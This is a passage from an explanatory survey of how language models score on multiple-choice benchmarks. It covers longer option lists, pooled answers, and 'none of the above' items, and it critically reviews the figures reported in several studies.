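AI researchers have instead added options. MMLU-Pro raised the number from MMLU's four to ten after scores on older benchmarks had begun to level off. It also added questions that need more reasoning, so the gap between a model's scores on the two benchmarks can't be used to isolate the effect of the six extra options.

The formula for luck limits how much of the gap could come from the lower floor. Going from four options to ten lowers a blind guesser's expected score by 15 points, but it lowers the expected score of a model that knows 80% of the answers by only 3, from 85% to 82%. If a strong model loses much more than that, the questions must be harder for it, or the new distractors must be drawing it away from answers it would otherwise have chosen. Some of the extra options may also be defensible answers, since MMLU-Pro contains questions with two defensible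 answers, such as the one about toucans and parrots. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give models the same questions with four options and with ten.

A benchmark can also lower the score expected from guessing without adding options. Eltahir and colleagues describe CircularEval, a 2024 method that asks each four-option item four times with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guessed independently each time would get credit for an average of one item in 4⁴ = 256.

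*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested how very long lists of options affect models' accuracy. The tasks included finding the passage that bears on a question (HotpotQA) and choosing a patient's diagnosis (MIMIC). On 1,000 HotpotQA items, increasing the number of options from five to 160 reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Alibaba's larger Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

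Lucky guessing explains almost none of this loss. By the formula, GPT-5.4 could identify about 98% of the diagnoses without guessing when it had five options, so it should still have scored about 98% with 640. A longer list also makes the prompt longer, so Lin and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text instead of options. On HotpotQA, the added text barely changed two models' scores and slightly raised Phi-4-mini's. On the diagnosis task, it lowered the three open models' scores by between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average. The added text was at most 7,520 tokens (word fragments), about half the length of a HotpotQA prompt with 160 options, so length may account for more of the loss than this test suggests.

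An option's position in the list also affects how often models choose it. The correct answers were spread evenly through the diagnosis lists, but with 160 options the open models made 46% to 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list. This preference remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, which suggests that it comes from the order of the options rather than a preference for small numbers. When the researchers moved the right answer later among the same distractors, Llama-3.1-8B chose it less often.

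Some of the lost accuracy can therefore be recovered without further training. When Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose from small groups of options and then compare the winners, its accuracy on HotpotQA with 160 options rose from 57.5% to 71.0%. They also had the model choose from several shuffled versions of the list and then choose among its own picks, but the paper reports both 76.5% and 54.4% for this method in what looks like the same setting, so its benefit is unclear.

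Whether a 160-option score is more informative than a five-option score depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that will choose billing codes from a hospital's catalogue has to handle long lists, so its preference for early entries is a real weakness. If the test is meant to measure how much medicine the model knows, that preference only distorts the score.

### Pooling the options of related questions

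Eltahir and colleagues propose a way to lengthen the list without writing any new options, which they call *answer pooling*. It works in four steps:

1. Take several questions that share a context, such as five questions about one story.
2. Put all their options into one shuffled list, merging any duplicates. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20.
3. Ask the model to match every question with one option, using no option twice.
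4. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions in ordinary multiple-choice form. The difference is the *elimination credit*.

For example, a student can answer the gold item by elimination, because ruling out Ag, Fe and Cu leaves only Au. Pooling its options with those of an item that asks for the symbol for tin (Sn, Ti, Tn and Pb) leaves that student with five options instead of one. A student who knows that gold is Au can still answer correctly.

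Pooling also makes it much harder to guess a whole group right. With five separate four-option items, a blind guesser has one chance in 4⁵ = 1,024. In the pool there are 20 options for the first question, 19 for the next, and so on:

$$20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16 = 1{,}860{,}480$$

The chance of a perfect assignment is therefore about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1,800 times lower. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20.

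Eltahir and colleagues pooled eight benchmarks and tested 18 models, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it was tested on. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The ranking of some models also changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 3.5 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 12B on the ordinary items but 2.1 points lower in the pool.

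Larger groups make a perfect assignment rarer, mostly because there are more questions to get right. When the group size on QuALITY went from three questions to six, the share of groups that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%. At those accuracies, independent answers would make about 34% and 7% of groups entirely right.

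A pool might lower scores just because the prompt is long and the matching task is awkward. To check, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the right answers and the length of the list, but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. They report these averages, for five models on QuALITY and seven on MMMU-Pro:

| Format | QuALITY | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
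| Ordinary multiple choice | 75.8% (4 options) | 39.5% (10 options) |
| Pool of related options | 59.6% (20 options) | 27.7% (30 options) |
| Pool of unrelated options | 84.2% (20 options) | 79.8% (30 options) |

On MMMU-Pro, the content of the options matters more than their number. Models did twice as well with 30 unrelated options as with ten relevant ones. In another of the paper's tests, only three of each question's nine wrong options went into the MMMU-Pro pool, and the resulting list of 12 was easier than the ordinary list of ten.

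Eltahir and colleagues conclude that the longer format does not reduce accuracy, but their control does not fully support this. Its unrelated options are so easy to reject that they could hide a real loss of accuracy from handling a long list. Another figure in the paper suggests such a loss. In the QuALITY pool, at least 82% of each model's choices came from the question's own four options. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 53% of the pooled questions, so it chose one of the question's original distractors on at least 35%, compared with 30% in the ordinary format. If pooling had only added new wrong answers, the model should not have chosen the original ones more often. For weak models, then, "elimination credit" probably includes some of the trouble with long lists that Lin and colleagues found.

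A pooled option can also be a second right answer. Screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 56% of the groups with no flagged questions entirely right, compared with 52% of all groups.

### Questions with no answer in the pool

Deleting an answer from the pool makes its question unanswerable, and the tester knows exactly which questions are affected. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five answers in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. They then gave the models the same questions as separate items, with the same answers missing. In one version the instructions permitted "none", and in the other "None of these answers is correct" was a printed option. Four of the eleven models show the range of results:

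| Model | Answered an unanswerable question: pool | Separate items, instruction only | Separate items, printed option | Declined an answerable question: pool | Separate items, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 3.2% | 26.8% |

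All eleven models answered fewer unanswerable questions when given separate items with a printed "none" option than when given the pool. All except Gemini 3.8 Flash also declined more questions that did have an answer. Qwen2.5-7B chose "none" on 62% of the unanswerable items and 27% of the answerable ones, so it evidently could tell them apart to some extent, but it also declined many questions unnecessarily.

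The comparison both splits up the pool and prints the option, and the instruction-only version separates the two effects. Nearly all of Gemma 3 27B's improvement came from splitting up the pool, and printing the option added only 2 points. For the two Qwen models, splitting up the pool did almost nothing, while printing the option cut the error rate by more than half. A model that doesn't know the answer has to reject 18 options before writing "none" in the pool but only three on a separate item, which may be why some models did so much better on separate items.

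A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how often it will answer when the correct option is missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on questions that still had a correct option, at 75.0% and 75.3%, but on questions without one, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave an answer 28% of the time and Flash-Lite 70%. The rate also varies by subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the models at declining, answered 17% of the unanswerable questions on QuALITY, 38% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and 54% on a benchmark of medical images.

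## How do language models score when the right answer is missing from the list?

Language models usually lose more points than students do when "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces the correct answer. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU items with and without this change, and the average score fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. In DiBattista and colleagues' experiment, students fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but later experiments found large losses on other exams too. Some models from 2026 lose much less.

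Researchers express the loss either in percentage points or relative to the original score, and the two are easy to confuse. The 28 models' average score fell by 38.8 percentage points, which is a relative loss of 53% from their original average of 73.8%. Tam and colleagues describe a "30–50% drop", which fits most of their models only if it means percentage points.

### Twenty-eight models on MMLU

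The models in this experiment ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The prompt told them to think step by step and then give a letter, but did not warn them that NOTA might be correct. In one version of the test, NOTA replaced the correct answer to every question. In another, it replaced one of the three wrong answers at random.

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but its score still fell from 90.8% on ordinary items to 65.7%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score on ordinary items and fell from 93.4% to 59.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku fell the most, from 80.2% to 20.6%, and was one of six models that ended below the 25% expected from random choice. The models' ranking also changed, with Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B scoring 12 points below Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary items but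 2 points above it when "none of the above" was correct.

NOTA lowered scores much less when it was a distractor. The average was 67.4%, and the models kept almost the same order as on the ordinary items (a correlation of 0.98). Tam and colleagues conclude that models treat a NOTA distractor much like any other wrong option. That is roughly right, but all 28 models scored lower than on the ordinary items. The right answer was still on the list, so models must have switched from it to NOTA more often than the removal of a distractor helped them.

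A model that avoids NOTA can score slightly higher when NOTA replaces a wrong option. In a separate experiment, Tam and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that they had trained further on questions without NOTA. It scored 63.2% on ordinary MMLU questions and 64.1% when NOTA replaced a wrong option, but only 28.5% when NOTA replaced the right answer. Because the model tended not to pick NOTA, replacing a wrong option usually left it with three options to choose from instead of four, so its guesses were right more often.

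NOTA lowers scores much more when it is the correct answer than when it is a wrong option, so a test that mixes the two cases is hard to interpret. Elhady and colleagues' WiCkeD (2025) replaces a random option with NOTA, which makes NOTA the correct answer on about one in four four-option items. With the averages from Tam and colleagues, such a test would give a score of 0.25 × 35.0 + 0.75 × 67.4 = 59.3%. The overall loss of 14.5 points would hide the difference between a loss of 38.8 points when NOTA is correct and 6.4 when it is wrong.

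### Were the remaining options wrong?

Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o screen MMLU items to keep out those with a second defensible answer. It followed written rules that excluded, for example, items whose options form a natural sequence. GPT-4o accepted 73% of the science and mathematics items but about half of the social science items. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 200 items and reported 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

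Those two figures cannot both be right. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa can never be larger than the observed agreement, $p_o$, so it is at most 0.724 when agreement is 72.4%. If the 72.4% is correct, the model and the human checkers disagreed on more than a quarter of the sample. That share is about as large as DeepSeek-V3's 25-point loss, so bad items could in principle explain a good part of the loss.

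Kim and Jung provide better evidence that bad items are not the main cause. They offered ABSTAIN instead of a NOTA option and published results from before and after they removed doubtful items. In a 400-item sample from many MMLU subjects, they found 34 items with another defensible answer and 26 with a doubtful key. They measured the gap between GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the original items and its rate of abstaining once the correct answer was removed. Dropping all 60 items only changed this gap from 40.1 to 40.5 points. On MMLU-Pro mathematics items, similar cleaning reduced the gap from 11.5 to 9.9 points for GPT-5 and from 19.9 to 17.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.

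The effect also varies widely by subject. GPT-5-mini's gap on the cleaned mathematics items was 11.9 points, less than a third of its gap on the mixed sample, though Kim and Jung warn that this is not a controlled comparison because the mathematics items also had more options. Tam and colleagues found the same pattern with NOTA, although their paper gives two sets of figures. The abstract reports a drop of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the results section reports 18% for college mathematics, 20% for high-school mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. In both sets, scores fall much less in mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question first, then check whether it is among the options.

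### Better discrimination, similar reliability

NOTA made the MMLU items better at separating strong models from weak ones. In science and mathematics, Tam and colleagues found that the discrimination index rose from 0.374 on ordinary items to 0.403 when NOTA was a wrong option and 0.469 when it was the correct answer. The index rose in the same order in the other three subject groups, with the smallest rise in the humanities, from 0.305 on ordinary items to 0.350 when NOTA was correct. Studies of students have mostly found either no clear change in discrimination or conflicting changes.

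With 28 models, the top and bottom 27% each contain only seven or eight, so a single model can change an item's discrimination index by more than 0.1. Averaging over thousands of items smooths out much of that noise, but the result still depends on which models the researchers chose. A higher index also doesn't show that the items measure knowledge better. If strong models differ from weak ones mainly in how readily they pick "none of the above", items whose correct answer is "none of the above" will have a high index even if they don't measure knowledge well.

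Reliability, measured by average KR-20, barely changed. It was between 0.95 and 0.97 on ordinary items and between 0.93 and 0.96 when NOTA was the correct answer. Only the humanities showed a statistically significant fall, from 0.965 to 0.933. These high values are unsurprising because the models' scores on the ordinary items ranged from 25% to 93%, and almost any long test would rank such a varied group consistently. A set of closely matched models would be a harder test of whether NOTA harms reliability.

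### Public and private exams

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, compared MMLU with UNED-Access 2024, a private exam that had never appeared online. The exam has 1,003 university-entrance questions in Spanish from eleven subjects. They used professional translations to run both tests in English and Spanish. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers" and asked the models for only the letter of the correct option.

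Their results table covers 16 models, although the text mentions 15. In each test's original language, the average relative loss was 57% on MMLU (about 36 percentage points) and 50% on the private exam (about 31 points). The researchers interpret the larger loss on MMLU as a sign that models had memorised public questions, but the exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

The results on the translated tests don't support that interpretation. If memorised wording caused the loss, models should lose more in a test's original language. The paper's abstract reports that they do, but the averages in the paper show slightly smaller losses in the original language. On MMLU, models lost 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, they lost 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

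The change in rankings is clearer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from second place on the ordinary English MMLU items, with 86%, to fifth place when the right answer was missing, with 40%. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, rose from eighth place to second, although its score fell from 72% to 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was first on both versions, with 89% and 65%.

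Relative loss can be misleading when a model starts from a low score. Meta's Llama-2-7B had the third-smallest relative loss on English MMLU, 27.5%, which makes it look more robust than GPT-4o. But its score fell from 40% to 29%, close to random guessing, while GPT-4o's fell from 84% to 58%. DeepSeek-R1-70B lost only 10% on the private exam in English, but it also started from a low score, with 60% of the ordinary questions right compared with 77% in Spanish.

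Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to remove items whose wording clashed with the new option, such as those that already included "all of the above", and kept 13,346 of the 14,042 MMLU items. They did not check whether the remaining options in each item were wrong. But models that appear in both experiments lost about as much as on Tam and colleagues' items, which had been screened for this. Llama-3-8B lost 38 points in each, and Mixtral-8x7B lost 39 in one and 40.5 in the other. Neither the screening nor the instruction to think step by step seems to have made much difference for these older models, unless the two effects cancelled out.

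Tam and colleagues' ordinary MMLU score for Mistral-7B is doubtful. They report 27.4%, barely above chance, while Sánchez Salido and colleagues report 59% for a model of the same name. The lower score probably reflects something other than missing knowledge, such as answers in the wrong format.

### Medical questions

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested eleven models on 3,154 four-option medical questions from MedQA (based on the American licensing exam), MedMCQA (based on Indian entrance exams) and the medical subjects of MMLU. They presented each question in several forms, one of which replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". In that form, GPT-5-mini's average score across the three sources fell from 90.6% to 64.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 55.2%. Four other changes to the multiple-choice format, such as removing the letters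 or always putting the right answer last, each lowered GPT-5-mini's score by less than 10 points.

The loss varied by question source. GPT-5-mini lost 20 points on the MMLU subjects, 22 on MedQA and 37.5 on MedMCQA. Three small models tuned for medicine each did worse on the NOTA-keyed items than the general model they were built from. Google's MedGemma-4B beat the general Gemma-3-4B by 9 points on ordinary questions, but scored 5.9% to Gemma's 15.0% when NOTA was correct.

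The prompt for models without built-in reasoning included an instruction to select "None of the provided options" if no other option seemed correct, while the prompt for reasoning models only requested the correct letter. This difference should have favoured the models without built-in reasoning, but Llama-3.3-70B, which had the instruction, lost 40 points, compared with 26.5 for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model.

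Medical questions are especially likely to have a defensible second answer. Many ask for the "most appropriate" treatment or next step, so after the best of four options is deleted, one of the remaining three is still the most appropriate of those listed. Cocchieri and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4.1 could rewrite to make sense without the options. This filter removed questions such as "all of the following except", but it did not establish that the other three options were unacceptable.

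*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) addressed this problem by using 68 items that clinicians had checked. Performance still fell by up to 38%, according to *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The set is small, so each item is worth about 1.5 percentage points, but the result makes it harder to blame the losses on poor items.

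Guo and colleagues also ran 17 models on harder material, including real cases from the medical journal JAMA's clinical challenge series. They replaced the right diagnosis or decision with "None of the Above" and told the models to choose it after ruling out the rest. With three distractors, GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 about 50%. Each extra distractor lowered GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "None of the Above" three to four times as much as it lowered accuracy on ordinary items.

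Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. Across the 17 models, it raised the rate of choosing NOTA by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. It changed average ordinary accuracy by less than a point on MedMCQA and MedQA, and lowered it by 2.0 points on the JAMA cases.

Guo and colleagues report that larger models show a wider gap between accuracy on ordinary items and accuracy on items where "none of the above" is the correct answer. Part of this is arithmetic, because the accuracy of a tiny model that scores near chance on ordinary items can't fall much further. A larger model can therefore have a wider gap and still score better on both kinds of item.

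### Are newer models better at it?

Early results were poor even when researchers gave models examples. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes tests in which some prompts began with example questions whose correct answer was "None of the above". No model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored above 48.5% when that option replaced the correct answer.

The table lists selected models in rough order of release. Eltahir and colleagues compared answer pooling with separate items that had a printed "none" option. Their results in the table come from those separate items, which the models answered with reasoning switched off.

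| Released | Model | Experiment | Ordinary items | Right answer missing | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B | Tam and colleagues, MMLU | 84.2% | 41.2% | 43.0 | 51% |
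| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Tam and colleagues, MMLU | 90.8% | 65.7% | 25.1 | 28% |
| 2025 | o3-mini | Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Eltahir and colleagues, QuALITY | 80.8% | 44.7% | 36.1 | 45% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cocchieri and colleagues, medical | 88.9% | 55.2% | 33.7 | 38% |
| 2025 | GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues, medical | 90.6% | 64.1% | 26.5 | 29% |
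| 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | Eltahir and colleagues, QuALITY | 86.3% | 66.3% | 20.0 | 23% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kim and Jung, mathematics, ABSTAIN instead of NOTA | 96.7% | 79.3% | 17.4 | 18% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Eltahir and colleagues, QuALITY | 95.5% | 89.7% | 5.8 | 6% |

The fall from 57 points to 6 overstates the progress, because the tests changed along with the models. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, lost 43 points on MMLU but only 8.4 on QuALITY (from 70.4% to 62.0%), almost as little as Gemini 3.8 Flash lost. QuALITY questions come with a passage that contains the evidence, and the prompt included an instruction to choose the "none" option "if, and only if" no listed answer was correct.

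Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and they suggest that newer models lose fewer points. Among OpenAI's models on English MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 57 points, GPT-4 Turbo 30, GPT-4o 26 and o3-mini 24. On QuALITY, Gemma 4 26B lost 16 points fewer than Gemma 3 27B, a similarly sized model from the previous generation. But Qwen3-8B lost 17.6 points on QuALITY, twice as many as the older Qwen2.5-7B.

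A model can also lose little on items where NOTA is correct because it chooses NOTA too readily. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "none" on 18.0% of the QuALITY items that listed a right answer, so it got at most 82.0% of them right. That is at least 13.5 points below its ordinary score, compared with a loss of 5.8 points when NOTA was correct. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the corresponding losses were at least 18.6 points and 3.6 points. The earlier MMLU experiment showed the reverse pattern, with most of the loss occurring when NOTA was correct. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, Gemini 3.8 Flash's losses were closer, at least 6.8 points when a right answer was listed and 5.8 when NOTA was correct.

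When the right answer is missing, the 2026 models in these experiments lose from about 4 points (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 20 points (Gemma 4 26B), both on QuALITY. GPT-5.2's 50% on the JAMA cases suggests that difficult medical questions remain much harder. None of the experiments includes the most capable models of late 2026, whose losses could be smaller than any of these figures.

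## Why do scores fall when "none of the above" is correct?

A model's score usually falls when NOTA replaces the right answer, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. Researchers have suggested five explanations, which the table applies to the gold item without Au. The options are NOTA, Ag, Fe and Cu, and the model wrongly chooses Ag.

| Explanation | Why the model chooses Ag | What we should see if this is the main cause |
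|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | It had only learned to pick "Au" when it saw this question | Large losses on published items, small ones on new items |
| Least wrong option | Ag looks better than Fe or Cu, and it picks the best option listed | Larger losses when the wrong options are more plausible |
| Learned expectation | NOTA was seldom the right choice in its training text | Smaller losses after training or examples in which NOTA is right |
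| Implied answer | The prompt asks for "the correct answer", so there must be one | Smaller losses when the instructions say there may be none |
| Faulty items | Doesn't apply to gold, but on some items a remaining option is acceptable | Little or no loss once reviewers remove those items |

All five explanations predict a low score, and more than one can be true of the same model, so a low score alone doesn't show which ones apply. The most useful experiments keep the items the same and change one other thing, such as the instructions.

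### Memorised answers

Sánchez Salido and colleagues designed their test to detect when models answer from memory. The words "None of the other answers" aren't connected to any particular question, so a model can't find them by association and has to reject every other option. They therefore treat a large drop in score as a sign that a model had been answering from memory.

That inference depends on what the model remembers. A student who has memorised that the symbol for gold is Au will look for it, see that it is missing and choose NOTA. Memory fails only a student who recognises Au on sight but can't recall it.

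Scores also fall on items that models are unlikely to have memorised. *Wait, that's not an option* describes a test of simple sums, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. GPT-4o got every sum right when one of the two options was correct. When both were wrong and the prompt gave no warning, it picked one of them every time. Models' scores fell almost as much on the private Spanish exam as on MMLU.

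Memorisation may still raise ordinary scores a little. *BenchMarker* used web searches and a language-model judge to estimate that 45% of a sample of MMLU items appear online. Ten models averaged 85% on those items and 75% on the rest. Even if memorisation caused the whole gap, it would add only about 4.5 points to the overall score. By comparison, o3-mini, one of the most robust models in the Spanish experiment, lost 24 points on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the models differed and the judge agreed with human checkers only 71% of the time.

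### Items that still have an acceptable answer

A model that picks one of the remaining options has not made a mistake if that option is also correct. MMLU-Pro is especially prone to this problem because language models wrote many of its extra distractors. *BenchMarker*'s judges estimated that the share of items with a correct distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but the options also include "does not change". If a researcher deletes "zero", a model that knows the answer will choose "does not change" and be marked wrong.

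The 22% is uncertain. The best judge for writing errors agreed with human labels 82% of the time, but a judge that never reported an error would have agreed 74% of the time. Kim and Jung had two chatbots screen the MMLU-Pro mathematics items, then made the final decisions themselves. They found another possible answer in only 6% of the items.

"Best answer" questions, such as the medical ones about the most appropriate treatment, are harder to clean. They test which treatment is best, but NOTA is correct only if every remaining treatment is unacceptable, and reviewers may disagree about whether the second-best treatment is good enough.

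Kim and Jung measured the effect of faulty items in mathematics. Among items that a model had solved in all three runs, removing the faulty ones lowered the rate of picking a remaining option from 13.5% to 10.2% for GPT-5 and from 23.0% to 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Faulty items thus explain about a quarter of GPT-5's apparent failures and a sixth of Claude Sonnet 5's. On the mixed-subject MMLU sample, removing faulty items lowered GPT-5-mini's rate only from 45.2% to 42.2%. Some of the remaining 42.2% may come from "best answer" items that passed the review, but only a very large number of such items could explain all of it.

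### Choosing the least wrong option

A model could do well on ordinary items by picking the strongest option without checking whether it is true. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tested this idea in 2024. For each model, the researchers kept only the MMLU and MedMCQA items that it had answered correctly under every order of the options. They turned each option into a separate question about whether that answer was correct. A model that treated its choice as the only correct answer should have accepted that option and rejected the others.

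Models often accepted wrong options when they judged each option alone. On the MMLU items, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but also 58% of the distractors, while GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers and 27% of the distractors. So a model could pick the right answer every time the researchers shuffled the options and still accept a wrong one shown alone. Part of this may be a general tendency to say yes, since a model judging one option has nothing to compare it with.

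The researchers also returned to items that a model had got wrong and asked it to select every correct option. On MMLU, GPT-4o's selections included the right answer 90% of the time and its original mistake 91% of the time. This suggests that it had treated both answers as plausible, although a model that selected nearly every option would produce the same figures. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

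*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. When NOTA was correct and the other choices were random, the models chose it on 93% to 100% of lists. On HotpotQA lists that kept the item's own distractors, they chose it on 79% to 88%. The rate was only 7% to 37% on lists of articles from the European Convention on Human Rights, where the model had to say which articles had been violated in a case. Someone had complained of a violation in each of those cases, so the listed articles probably looked relevant. The least-wrong explanation predicts this pattern, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

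It also fits the smaller losses in mathematics, where a model can check the options against its own calculation. On the private Spanish exam, translated into English, o3-mini's chance-corrected score in mathematics was 98% both on ordinary items and when "None of the other answers" was correct. In literature, where a model has to judge how well each option fits, its score fell from 65% to 5%. Kim and Jung's results suggest that the calculation itself matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked a remaining option on 13.6% of the mathematics items it had solved when it could write out its reasoning, and on 69.5% when the prompt told it not to explain. (The two rates cover different items, because the model also solved far fewer without written reasoning.)

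### Instructions that imply an answer

A prompt that asks for the letter of the correct answer implies that the list contains one. *Wait, that's not an option* tested how much this matters by giving models two wrong options, no NOTA option, and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". One version of the prompt added a warning that the answer might not be listed, one added nothing, and one ordered the model to choose. The model got credit for pointing out the problem or giving the right answer. These are some of the results on simple sums:

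| Model | Accuracy with one right option | Credit with a warning | Credit with no guidance | Credit when ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently detect that both answers were wrong, because a one-sentence warning made it reject both almost every time. Its score of 0.1% without the warning is therefore weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic or whether it can reject options. The low scores partly measure how closely a model follows instructions, since replying "neither" violates a prompt that allows only A or B.

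The same explanation fits what happened when the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one. Neither noun is a plausible sum, so it is hard to see how one could look less wrong than the other. Llama 3.1-405B and Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, however, always objected.

Llama 3.1-405B's results on the sums don't fit as well, because it objected more often when ordered to choose than when given no guidance. The prompt's wording may be the reason. With no guidance, the model objected an average of 80% of the time across six versions of the prompt, compared with 42.5% for the original version. A score from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of this ability.

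Training changes how readily a model objects, though not always in the same direction. With no guidance, the version of Qwen2-Math-7B trained only to predict text objected to 99% of the faulty sums, while the version trained further on human preferences objected to 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate fell from 92% to 12% after training to follow instructions, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences. The researchers suggest that models pick up the habit of choosing between bad answers from human raters. In 50 examples they checked from a public dataset of human preferences, over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. The sample is small, and it doesn't show that these errors caused the models' behaviour.

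People make the same mistake, but less often than the paper suggests. Its 50 volunteers answered an average of 26.5 of 27 ordinary questions correctly and spotted an average of 2.02 of the three questions with no right option. Fourteen people spotted none. The paper's claim that over 80% struggled with these questions contradicts its own numbers. An average of 2.02 means 101 successes in total, so at least 29 of the other 36 people must have spotted all three.

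### When the prompt says there may be no answer

Kim and Jung (October 2026) told models in their main instruction to reply ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct, so a model that noticed the problem could report it without disobeying the prompt. The prompt also stated that a right answer would score 4 points, a wrong one minus 1 and abstaining 0. Guessing probably added few items to the set solved in all three runs, since a model picking at random from ten options has a one in a thousand chance of being right three times in a row.

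GPT-5's error rate of 10.2% therefore comes from 1,080 items it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 19.4% comes from 1,051 such items. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B had the lowest error rate of the nine models, 8.6%, but about a quarter of its replies on the altered mathematics items were incomplete or unreadable and weren't counted.

Kim and Jung then varied the penalty and the instruction separately for six models. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option on items it had solved. The first three columns of results use the "none correct" instruction, and the last two keep the 1-point penalty.

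| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
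| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |

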